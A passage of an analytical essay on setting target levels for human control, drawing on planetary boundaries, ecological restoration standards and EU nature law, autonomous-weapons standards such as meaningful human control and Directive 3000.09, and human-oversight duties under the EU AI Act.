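The argument is weakest for processes with no known global threshold. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge that land use is one. Biodiversity is also difficult, and they describe their limit of ten extinctions a year per million species as very preliminary. *How useful are “planetary boundaries”?* (2009), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, calls that number "a complete shot in the dark" and objects that Rockström and colleagues then present it as a firm limit.

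Rockström and colleagues reply that a process can be dangerous without a global threshold of its own. Clearing forests removes a store of carbon, which could push the climate over its threshold, and many local collapses can add up to a global problem. These are good reasons to limit deforestation, but they don't explain why cropland should cover at most 15% of the land rather than 12% or 20%.

A better reply is to set the limit at the scale where the mechanism works. Rockström, Gupta and colleagues propose that at least 20% to 25% of every square kilometre of farmland or city should remain in a fairly natural state. They chose such a small area because the insects that pollinate crops and eat pests travel only a few hundred metres, so a forest in another region can't replace nearby habitat. About two thirds of the land that people dominate is below this limit. The limit hardly depends on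 the Holocene, since it is based on what the insects need.

Other critics object to measuring distance from the Holocene at all. *Beyond Planetary Boundaries*, from the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, argues that the measure is highly misleading because so much of the change has been good for people, such as replacing forests with farmland that fed billions. Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist (2012) reviewed the evidence for the institute in *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*. Blomqvist says in Scientific American's *Walking the Line* that the real limits are our ability to grow enough food and keep a healthy climate.

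The boundaries do not require a return to the Holocene, so this objection is not decisive. The carbon dioxide boundary is 70 ppm above the pre-industrial level, and supporters of the framework accept a warmer future, as *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* does. *Sounding the Alarm*, a paper on health, argues that the processes behind the damage benefited humanity but have gone past a "sweet spot". Blomqvist agrees that the Holocene climate is desirable. The two sides agree most on climate change, where there is good evidence for thresholds, and least where nobody has found one.

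Any limit can also serve as permission. If a factory may release ten tonnes of a pollutant a year, its managers have little reason to stop at six. A government might likewise treat the gap between the present level and a planetary boundary as room to use up. The safety margin gives some protection, but *Sounding the Alarm* points out that nobody knows its size and that some harm to health begins far below the boundaries. The gap is also smaller than it seems, because Rockström and colleagues set each boundary on the assumption that the world had not crossed any of the others. The world has now crossed seven, so the remaining two may no longer be safe at their stated levels.

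### What is missing for human control

A past state can ground a limit only where there is both a long record of societies doing well in that state and a known mechanism by which leaving it causes harm. The carbon dioxide boundary is convincing because it has both. Societies did well within the Holocene range for a long time, and moving outside it causes harm through known mechanisms such as melting ice. The extinction boundary has a similar record but no established global mechanism, and its number looks like a guess.

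The record of human influence over society is as long as the climate record, since every society of the Holocene depended on people. But nobody measured how much influence people had, and it cannot be reconstructed from ice cores as past climate can, so we cannot use the record to show that any particular level is safe.

The bigger gap is that nobody has tested the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which institutions stop depending on people. Climate scientists can test their mechanisms against physics and against earlier periods when the Earth was warmer or colder. There is no such test for a whole society that stops needing people, so nobody can say at what point the harm would begin, or whether it would come suddenly. The thresholds in the RAND model are exact, but they apply to groups with known voting rules. Until someone tests the mechanism, a campaign to keep human influence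 at its 2015 level has far less evidence behind it than the 350 ppm limit does.

A single institution is easier to study because there are many like it. Suppose trials in a hundred housing offices showed that wrong refusals start to go uncorrected once the share of decisions that officials can really change falls below a point somewhere between 50% and 70%. A higher share is safer, so the limit would be set at the cautious, upper end of that range, 70%. Office A, at 75%, would be just inside the limit and office B, at 40%, would be far outside it, whatever their shares were five years ago.

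## When should a target follow function instead of history?

The 70% limit in the invented housing trials is a functional target, meaning it is defined by what a system must be able to do, whatever its past. People who repair damaged ecosystems have argued over such targets for decades. Some want to rebuild what was there before, an aim called historical fidelity. Others want an ecosystem that performs functions such as storing carbon or holding back floods, even if its species are new to the place.

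### The reference ecosystem

In the second edition of the Society for Ecological Restoration's *International Principles and Standards for the Practice of Ecological Restoration*, Gann, McDonald and colleagues (2019) tell restorers to choose a native reference ecosystem. This is a model of the condition the site would be in today if nobody had degraded it.

A reference ecosystem is a model of what a site would be like today if people had not degraded it, so it is not quite a historical baseline. If a farmer cleared a wood in 1950 and the climate has since become drier, the model describes the wood that would be growing there now, in the drier climate. Old records and intact woods nearby are evidence for the model, but the wood it describes may never have existed.

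Restorers compare the site with the reference ecosystem on six attributes: absence of threats, physical conditions such as soil and water, species composition, structural diversity, ecosystem function, and exchanges with the surrounding landscape. Each attribute gets up to five stars. As a rough guide, a site with about a quarter of the reference ecosystem's native species earns three stars for species composition, and one with more than 80% earns five. A wheel-shaped chart shows each attribute separately, so if a wood stores plenty of carbon but has few of its old species, the shortage is still visible. Restorers judge function against the reference ecosystem too, so a plantation gets no extra credit for storing more carbon than the native wood would.

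*International Restoration Standards*, a summary of the second edition, includes a decision tree for sites that no longer suit their old ecosystem. Suppose a riverside wood has died because a dam upstream took its water. The restorers first ask whether it is feasible and desirable to reverse the change, perhaps by releasing more water from the dam. If it isn't, they ask whether another native ecosystem, such as dry grassland, would suit the site as it is now. They look for some other restorative way to manage the land only if no native ecosystem would suit it.

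The third edition of *International principles and standards for the practice of ecological restoration* (Gann, McDonald and colleagues, June 2026) keeps the emphasis on native ecosystems and puts numbers on more of the star ratings. According to Mongabay's *Updated standards make the case for restoration* (2026), the stars describe how far a site has recovered and do not grade the project, since full recovery may not be possible everywhere. An excellent team may have worked on a badly degraded forest that has two stars.

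### When the old ecosystem cannot return

Hobbs, Higgs and Harris (2009), in *Novel ecosystems*, argued that many places have changed too much for restorers to aim for their past state. They distinguish hybrid ecosystems, which keep some of their old character and might still return to it, from novel ones, which have changed so much that return may be impossible. On an island, for example, introduced trees may have altered the soil while the birds that spread the native trees' seeds have died out. A manager who clears the introduced trees every year may get bare ground and more weeds. Hobbs and his co-authors would have her ask what the new forest can do, such as protect the soil or shelter the remaining native animals.

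Murcia, Aronson and colleagues (2014) replied in *A critique of the 'novel ecosystem' concept* that nobody had shown how to recognise the point of no return, and that the obstacle is often a lack of money or political will, which can change. They also feared that people would use the label to excuse loss. If a government agrees that a ruined forest is "novel", a mining company may avoid paying to restore it, and the next company has less reason to be careful. Aronson and Kingsley Dixon, another of the critics, later helped write the third edition of the standards.

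A trial can often settle the factual part of this dispute for a particular site. The island's manager could clear a few hectares, plant native seedlings and see whether they survive. The worry about excuses is harder to remove, because the company that would have to pay for restoration has an interest in finding it impossible. Requiring a serious attempt at restoration before anyone can declare a site novel would help, though it would waste money at sites that are beyond recovery.

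Critics of the concept can also point out that function is hard to restore. Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues (2012), in *Structural and functional loss in restored wetland ecosystems*, pooled results from 621 wetlands. Even a century after restoration, biological structure (mostly the plants) was on average 26% below that of reference sites, and biogeochemical function (mostly carbon storage in the soil) was 23% below. Choosing function over fidelity would have made the target only slightly easier to reach.

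Higgs, one of the three scientists who made the case for novel ecosystems, also defends the use of history. In *The changing role of history in restoration ecology* (2014), Higgs, Falk and colleagues argue that historical knowledge remains vital as a guide even where managers can no longer copy the past. Scars in old tree rings might show that a pine forest burned lightly every ten years until people began putting the fires out. A manager could then bring back frequent light fires without trying to recreate the forest of 1850.

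History is also useful because nobody can list everything an ecosystem does. George Gann, the standards' lead author, told Mongabay that the first edition was meant to avoid the damage done by narrow targets. A project that aims only to store carbon, for example, can meet its target with a plantation of a single tree species that provides few other benefits, such as food for insects and birds. Bringing back the old species is a rough safeguard, because they supported the forest's other functions before anyone thought to measure those functions.

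### Cordgrass and rails in San Francisco Bay

The two kinds of target came into conflict in the tidal marshes of San Francisco Bay. In the 1970s, engineers planted a cordgrass from the Atlantic coast, which crossed with the native cordgrass. The hybrid spread over more than 800 acres, and a programme to eradicate it began in 2005. But the California clapper rail, an endangered marsh bird, had begun nesting and sheltering in the hybrid. Lampert, Hastings and colleagues (2014) studied the conflict in *Optimal approaches for balancing invasive species eradication and endangered species management*.

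| Target | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the historical vegetation | Area of hybrid cordgrass | down by about 90% |
| A marsh that shelters the rail | Number of rails, 2005 to 2011 | down by nearly half |

A manager would have reported a success after measuring only the vegetation, but would have stopped the work after measuring only the rails. The native cordgrass grew back slowly, so for years the birds had neither plant to hide in.

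Keeping the hybrid would have met the functional target for the rail but not for shorebirds, because the hybrid grows over the open mud where they feed. A functional target needs to specify what the marsh has to do and for which species.

Lampert and colleagues calculated that the best plan was to remove the hybrid more slowly and plant native cordgrass. A marsh full of native cordgrass would satisfy both targets. The targets conflicted during the transition to that marsh, and this conflict can't be predicted from a target that specifies only the final state.

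### How European law combines the two

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1991 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Nature Restoration Regulation, uses both history and function. It requires restoration measures on at least 20% of the EU's land and 20% of its sea by 2030, and in all ecosystems that need them by 2050. For each protected habitat type, such as a kind of heath or dune, every country also has to work out a "favourable reference area". In simplified notation,

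$$F = \max(C, V)$$

where $C$ is the area the habitat covers now and $V$ is the smallest area that would keep it viable in the long term, with its typical species and its significant variations across its natural range.

Suppose a country had 1,500 square kilometres of heath in 1950 and has 600 today, and ecologists think a total of 900 would be viable. A historical target would require another 900 square kilometres. A reference area set at the viable total requires only 300 more, with measures in place on 30% of that (90 square kilometres) by 2030, 60% by 2040 and all of it by 2050.

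Countries must still consider historical records, along with projected climate change, when they estimate the reference area. Old maps might show that heath once grew in wet western valleys as well as on dry eastern hills, and 900 square kilometres of dry heath would not preserve the wet variety. Climate projections might show that some of the old sites will become too hot. The records help ecologists estimate what is viable, but they do not make the 1950 area of 1,500 square kilometres the target.

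The European Commission originally wanted to specify how far back countries must look. Its proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)304* (2022), referred to documented losses over "at least the last 70 years". The final law refers only to "records of historical distribution". A country can use good maps from 1800 if it has them, but no minimum period requires it to count earlier losses.

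Under the definition, the reference area also can't be smaller than the present area. If the country had 1,000 square kilometres of heath today and 900 would be viable, the reference area would still be 1,000. Viability alone can't justify the extra 100, although uncertainty about the estimate might.

The law requires quality as well as area. A habitat is in "good condition" if its structure, functions and typical species are sound enough to maintain it in the long term. Countries must put measures in place on 30% of the habitat area that is not in good condition by 2030, rising to 90% by 2050. For the 2030 target, they count only habitat whose condition they know. If a country knows that 200 square kilometres are in poor condition and has not studied another 400, it must put measures in place on 30% of the 200, or 60 square kilometres. The Commission's proposal treated unstudied habitat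 as in poor condition, which would have raised the requirement to 180 square kilometres.

The law also limits the excuse that worried Murcia and colleagues. A country that considers it impossible to restore the whole reference area by 2050 can choose a lower share of at least 90%, but it must justify this in its plan. Outside protected sites, however, the law excuses deterioration if climate change directly caused an unavoidable transformation of the habitat.

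Some of the other targets measure change from a recent date. The farmland bird index starts at 100 in September 2025. By 2050 it should reach 130 in countries with historically more depleted populations and 115 in the rest. If a country had lost 60% of its farmland birds since 1980, its 1980 level would be 250 on this index, so reaching 130 would bring it to only about half its 1980 level. A country that had lost 20% would be at 92% of its 1980 level when it reached 115.

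For urban green space, the law uses first a historical baseline and then a target. Countries must have no net loss by the end of 2030 compared with 2024. After that, green space must increase until it reaches a "satisfactory level", which each country must set by 2030 using the latest scientific evidence. The baseline prevents further losses while countries work out how much is enough.

Many of the figures are late. Only Austria, Bulgaria, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain submitted draft national plans by the 1 September 2026 deadline, according to Eunews' *Twenty EU countries do not have a draft of the Nature Restoration* (2026). The Commission said it would rather help the other 20 finish than start legal proceedings immediately.

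*66 700 hectares à restaurer en mer* (Vos Actualités, 2026) reports that France sent its draft restoration plan on 9 October. France plans to take restoration measures on 667 square kilometres of marine habitat by 2030, and to improve knowledge of 1,979 square kilometres, half of the area concerned. The draft leaves out free-flowing rivers until a revision in 2031, although the EU aims to restore 25,000 kilometres of them by 2030. The Commission is due to assess the draft by March 2027, and the final version should follow in September.

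The definitions may change too. The reference areas serve the goal of favourable conservation status, set by the Habitats Directive of 1992. In November 2026 the Commission put a review of that directive back on its agenda, according to the European Environmental Bureau's *Von der Leyen’s Commission threatens to dismantle EU nature laws despite opposition* (2026), a statement by groups campaigning against any revision.

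### The argument from origin

Robert Elliot would not accept a functional copy as a full replacement for a natural landscape, however well it worked. In *Faking Nature* (1982), he considers the claim that mining destroys nothing of value if the company restores the landscape afterwards. He compares the restored landscape to a forged painting. Someone who expects a Vermeer and receives a perfect copy has lost something, even if she can't see the difference, because she cares who painted it. Elliot thinks part of a wild landscape's value similarly comes from the natural processes that formed it, and a company can't recreate that history. He still sees some value in restoration, since a restored dune is better than a pit.

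Cohen's conservatism, discussed earlier, was about keeping valuable things that exist. Elliot explains why a replacement might be worth less than the original even if it has the same qualities. His argument counts against historical fidelity as much as against functional targets, because a dune with five stars for every attribute would still be a copy. It is a good reason to limit the destruction of the dunes that remain, but once a dune has gone, it doesn't help restorers choose between aiming for the old species and aiming for a dune that holds back the sea.

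People also shaped many treasured landscapes. Restoring heath or grassland under the EU regulation can mean cutting down trees and bringing back mowing or grazing, so freedom from human interference can't be what makes these habitats valuable. A defender of Elliot could answer that a meadow mown for centuries has a history that a newly sown one lacks. That is plausible, but it makes continuity the source of value instead of untouched nature.

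Human control raises a similar question about whether people value a human decision for what it achieves or because a person made it. Suppose software wrongly refuses 200 housing applicants a year. Officials who review the refusals correct 140 of these mistakes, and a second program would correct 170.

If the purpose is to correct errors, the target might be 160 corrections a year. The officials miss it and the program meets it, so the office should use the program. If the purpose is for a person to judge each applicant's case, the target is the share of refusals that an official has really considered. The program does not raise that share, even if it corrects all 200 mistakes. More accurate software would reduce the corrections needed but not the cases a person ought to judge.

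An official who signs refusals without reading them fails by both standards. She corrects nothing, and her signature falsely indicates that the decision was hers.

The answer may depend on the decision. Few applicants care who adds up their income, but many would want a person to decide whether they lose their home. The office could require an official to judge every case in which a family might be evicted. For all other cases, it could set a target for correcting errors, whether a person or a program finds them.

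## What do standards of meaningful human control require?

The argument for having a person judge every case seems even stronger when a machine might kill someone than when a family might lose its home. The oldest explicit standards for human control over machines concern weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners, governments and philosophers have proposed several since 2012, but few are exact enough to determine whether a particular weapon meets them.

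### Two rival phrases

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) called for international law to require such control over individual attacks. The British government had already promised that its weapons would always be under human control, without explaining what that meant. In June 2013 a minister told Parliament that some defensive weapons could already operate automatically, but that a person always set the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). In that sense, an officer controls a ship's gun if she sets it to fire at anything approaching above a certain speed, even if the gun then selects every target.

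The word "meaningful" excludes control that exists only in form. In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that a person must do more than press a button when a computer tells her to. This sets a minimum but doesn't specify how much more she must do. The word "individual" is also hard to apply, because an officer who launches a swarm of drones makes one decision that may lead to fifty strikes.

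The United States chose different words in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement when she decides to launch a weapon, even if she can't control it afterwards. The directive does not define "appropriate", so the level can differ from one weapon to another.

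Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Operators need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

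None of this bans any particular weapon, as then-Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said in a press briefing quoted by Breaking Defense. Outsiders also can't check whether the military follows the procedure. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the Pentagon repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through the review.

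The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later, worried that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the renamed Department of War's official list of directives, still showed the 2023 version.

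Military practice can change even if the directive's wording does not. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human initiates actions. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The planned move from initiating to monitoring can be measured against past practice but not against the directive, because monitoring might also be an "appropriate" level of judgement.

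### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define what makes control meaningful. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, which apply to the machine together with the people and procedures around it.

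The tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one designer or user of the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects.

Suppose a commander launches a drone that circles for up to six hours and dives at any enemy radar it detects. She has checked that no civilians are near the radars, but the drone can't detect civilians. If a family takes shelter beside a radar in the third hour, there is a strong reason not to attack, but the drone attacks anyway. The system fails the tracking condition because it can't respond to that reason.

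A time limit would reduce the problem. If civilians have a 5% chance of arriving in any given hour, the chance that they arrive during a six-hour flight is $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%. Limiting the flight to one hour would cut the chance to 5%. The commander would then have more control in the tracking sense, although she would still not approve each strike.

The drone may also fail the tracing condition. Suppose its engineers know that it sometimes mistakes a weather radar for an enemy one, but they assume the army checks for weather stations. The commander knows she will have to answer for the attack but has never heard of the fault. If nobody has both the engineers' knowledge and the commander's sense of responsibility, the attack can't be traced to anyone in the required way.

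A housing office can fail in the same two ways. Suppose the law requires applicants for housing benefit to have lived in the city for a year but exempts people who have fled violence at home, and the software does not apply the exemption. An auditor could test tracking by submitting 100 invented applications that qualify for the exemption. If the software refuses all of them and officials correct 70, the office as a whole responds to this reason 70% of the time. Tracing fails if the programmers know the exemption is missing but think officials apply it, while officials think the software does.

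The account is stricter than a rule that a person must approve every decision, because an official who approves refusals without understanding them may satisfy neither condition. It is more permissive in another respect, because the office's score rises to 100% if the programmers add the exemption, even though no official gains more power to change a decision. An applicant who wants someone to be able to correct mistakes the programmers did not foresee also needs control in the narrower sense.

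Tracking also depends on which reasons count. The auditor can score the office on the exemption because the law makes it relevant. In war, a commander's reason to destroy a radar quickly may conflict with the reason to wait until a family has left, and the tracking condition alone doesn't determine which should take priority.

### Four properties that engineers can test

In *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2022), Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties and discussed how they apply to automated vehicles and hiring software. The table pairs each property with invented tests for the drone and the housing office.

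| Property | Test for the drone | Test for the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| People define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate | Does it turn back at the edge of the approved area? | Does it pass every possible eviction to an official? |
| People and software have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other | Can the commander predict which of 20 objects it would attack? | Can officials predict which of 20 applications it would refuse? |
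| A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority | Can the responsible officer call off an attack in time? | Can the responsible official change a refusal? |
| The system's actions are linked to people who know they are responsible | Do records identify an officer who knows she answers for each strike? | Do records identify an official who knows he answers for each refusal? |

The third property prevents an organisation from satisfying the tracing condition with a scapegoat. An army could train an officer to understand the drone perfectly and tell her she is responsible, but blaming her would be unfair if she had no way to stop it.

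The 80% target for the two invented housing offices concerns this third property, since it is the share of decisions that officials have the authority, time and information to change. An office could reach 80% and still have software that ignores the exemption. An auditor who used all four properties would notice the problem, but would have to decide how many correct predictions out of 20 are enough.

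### How much control did soldiers have before?

One way to choose a level is to look at how much control soldiers have had over earlier weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a primer for an American think tank, Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned against demanding more control than people have ever had in war. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 American directive, as he notes in a commentary on its successor (Scharre, 2023), and Horowitz later helped to oversee that policy at the Pentagon.

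Horowitz and Scharre had a practical reason for comparing autonomous weapons with earlier ones. Second World War bomber crews dropped unguided bombs from a great height and could not see who was underneath. A standard that required soldiers to see every person at risk would forbid most bombing and artillery, and would not identify anything new about autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also wanted designers to test the weapon and armies to train its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively. A well-run army could already meet those requirements with existing weapons.

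Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which criticised the British government, also asked it to explain how human control works for existing weapons. The answer would have shown what the government meant by "control", whether or not existing control was enough.

A new standard may reasonably demand more than past practice did. In 1977, governments adopted a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that forbids attackers from bombing separate military targets in a city as if they were one, as bomber fleets did in the Second World War. Most countries have also banned anti-personnel landmines, which armies had used for decades. A buried mine may explode years after it was laid, so almost any drone would be under closer human control than a mine. Directive 3000.09 does not cover mines. Technology can also make greater control easier, since a drone's camera may let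 a commander see what a bomber crew could not.

Human control was not always good in the past either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which he commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all suggested that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised his men to fire. Although people made every decision, they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

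Ramos still wants people to make such decisions in ground combat, because he thinks computers calculate probabilities but do not judge what they see. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing. His story doesn't show that human judgement is more reliable, and he says AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the information he had. The story better supports the case for tracing, since he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

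Horowitz and Scharre are right that a standard should be achievable and should distinguish autonomous weapons from ordinary ones. Past practice helps with both, but it can't show that humans had enough control in the past.

### The outcome in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Before formal talks began in 2017, the British government called working definitions of these weapons and of "human control" an essential first step, according to Article 36's *UK government*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that countries still had not agreed on a definition of either term.

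The drafts that the chair of the expert group circulated in 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American "judgment" with the campaigners' "control". It also echoes British policy, under which weapons are unacceptable if they attack without "context-appropriate human involvement". In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, British campaigners welcomed the recognition that there should be a limit but complained that the policy lacked detail.

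The expert group had already agreed on more specific measures in its 2023 report, which called on countries to limit, where necessary, the types of target a weapon may attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Inspectors could measure at least some of these limits in hours or square kilometres, though the limits do not settle what good judgement is.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The parties decide by consensus,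 so any of them can block an agreement. A month earlier, in a United Nations committee that decides by vote, 163 countries had supported a call to negotiate an instrument.

The Review Conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord, which could mean drafting a treaty or voluntary guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. Beatrice Fihn, who founded a group that promotes international law, said in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that governments were merely postponing the matter for two more years. The wording commits countries to so little that both could be right.

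### The decision to use nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on a much simpler standard. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This target can't be partly met. If people made 99 out of 100 launch decisions and a machine made the other, the target would be missed, because its purpose is to prevent even one launch by a machine.

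The statement is simple because it covers only the final decision. A president might have a few minutes to respond to a warning from software and have to choose from options the software selected. She would satisfy the statement by making the choice herself, even if the software had determined most of what she knew. Moon and Boudreaux's model of decisive coalitions treats such a selection of options as a separate way for people to lose influence. The danger is realistic because the Pentagon wants to use AI to process information for commanders in a network meant to include nuclear command, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

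American senators have proposed a similar prohibition alongside a much vaguer standard. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that their version of this year's defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to deploy a nuclear weapon. The bill would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, without describing them. An inspector with full access could check compliance with the prohibition but would have to decide what the human-judgment requirement means.

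### What can be scored, and why governments stay vague

The standards allow very different kinds of assessment, even for an inspector who can see everything.

| Standard | What the inspector could check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Share of test cases in which the outcome responds to a relevant reason | A score |
| Limits on duration and area | Hours and square kilometres | A score |
| Tracing | Whether there is a person who understands the system and her responsibility | Pass or fail |
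| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Whether the required officials gave approval | Pass or fail |
| US–Chinese nuclear statement | Whether a person makes the decision | Pass or fail |
| "Meaningful", "appropriate" or "context-appropriate" | Nothing, until someone defines the word | None |

A pass-or-fail test can miss a gradual loss of control. A country that promises only that it will never use a "fully autonomous" weapon can hand nine of a weapon's ten functions to AI and keep its promise. Enemark told a British parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that partial automation might already reduce human control to a morally unacceptable level. A score for tracking could reveal such a decline, but it would need a minimum to show when control had become unacceptable. For the senior review, an inspector can check that officials signed but can't tell from the signatures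 whether they considered the weapon carefully.

Governments have several reasons to prefer undefined words. Such words make consensus easier, since countries that disagree about how much control is enough can all accept "context-appropriate" and interpret it differently. Governments also want to keep their options open. The new American targeting doctrine warns that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and a precise limit might forbid a weapon the Pentagon later wants.

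Another reason is that a country obeying a precise rule could not be sure that its rivals were obeying it too. During the Cold War, inspectors could distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the outwardly identical SS-25 by measuring the neutrons each emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no comparable method exists for AI. Two identical drones might run different software, and an army could change the software after the inspectors left.

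The best argument for flexible wording is that the right amount of control depends on the setting. A ship under attack by dozens of missiles may have no time for a person to approve each shot, and there are few civilians on the open sea. A patrol in a crowded street needs much closer control. But governments could publish a separate limit for each setting, such as ten minutes of autonomous operation in a city and six hours at sea. Directive 3000.09 already distinguishes between settings by exempting the defence of ships and bases from senior review. A government could still change its published limits, but other people could see when it had lowered its standard.

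## Can the EU's duty of human oversight be turned into target levels?

The EU AI Act covers civilian systems, but it is about as vague as the weapons standards on how much human control it requires. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them, but it doesn't specify how effective the oversight has to be. The Act treats many systems in hiring, credit scoring, medicine and public administration as high-risk, and the software in the two invented housing offices would probably count too. An inspector could spend a week in each office and still not know whether its oversight met the requirements of Article 14.

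### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 requires oversight to aim to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to be "commensurate" with the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. Read literally, the duty to minimise risks has no upper limit, because an office could always hire another official to check more files. The "commensurate" requirement allows an office to check a change of address less carefully than an eviction, but the law doesn't specify how carefully it must check either one.

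Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with amendments up to July 2026, lists five abilities that overseers must have. They must be able to understand the system's limits and notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard the output, and stop the system safely. People can have each of these abilities to different degrees. For example, an official who notices one in ten of the software's wrong refusals and an official who notices nine in ten are both able to override it.

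The only number is in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to police work, border control, migration or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The rule sets how many people check a match, but not how well they check it. Suppose each of two officers catches 60% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both miss $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ of false matches, so together they catch 84%. If the second officer just trusts the first, they catch only 60%.

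Article 14 sets duties for the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, and Article 26 for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from a German engineering association, also covers the deployer's duties to look after the input data and to suspend use when risks appear. These duties don't come with a target level either. Splitting duties between provider and deployer also makes it harder to assign blame, because officials may miss errors when the provider's screen hides the relevant facts or when the deployer gives them 90 seconds per case.

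Companies do not have to comply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real. A city that buys housing software could refuse to pay until its officials show they can catch the software's mistakes.

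### Who is filling the gap

European standards bodies are best placed to turn "effectively" into something an inspector can check. Once the EU recognises such a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the Act. Few companies will then have a reason to do more than the standard requires.

The standard on oversight is still a draft, and its place in the series has changed. At first, one document, prEN 18229-1, was going to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. In October 2025 the standards bodies announced an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up their work on AI, as described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). By May 2026, Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. Human oversight is now in Part 3, prEN 18229-3, on which the German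 standards institute took public comments until 7 October 2026.

The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suggests that Part 3 will be more concrete than the Act. It lists clauses on how quickly overseers must react, what to do when they are overloaded, and testing for automation bias. But a single pass mark is unlikely. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is not specific to any sector, so the same clauses have to suit an insulin pump and a program that grades exams.

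In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In one example, a program proposes an amount of aid that does not match a family's income. The official has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the right range. The guide does not specify how many planted errors an official must catch.

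The framework that Gaube and colleagues published in May 2026 also sets no target level. It includes a template in which an organisation records who oversees the system, when they should intervene and what measurable results it expects, such as fewer errors, but the organisation has to supply the figures itself. When Gaube and colleagues tried the template on a hiring system, they found that two overseers might each leave the work to the other. The same could happen under the two-person rule for biometric matches.

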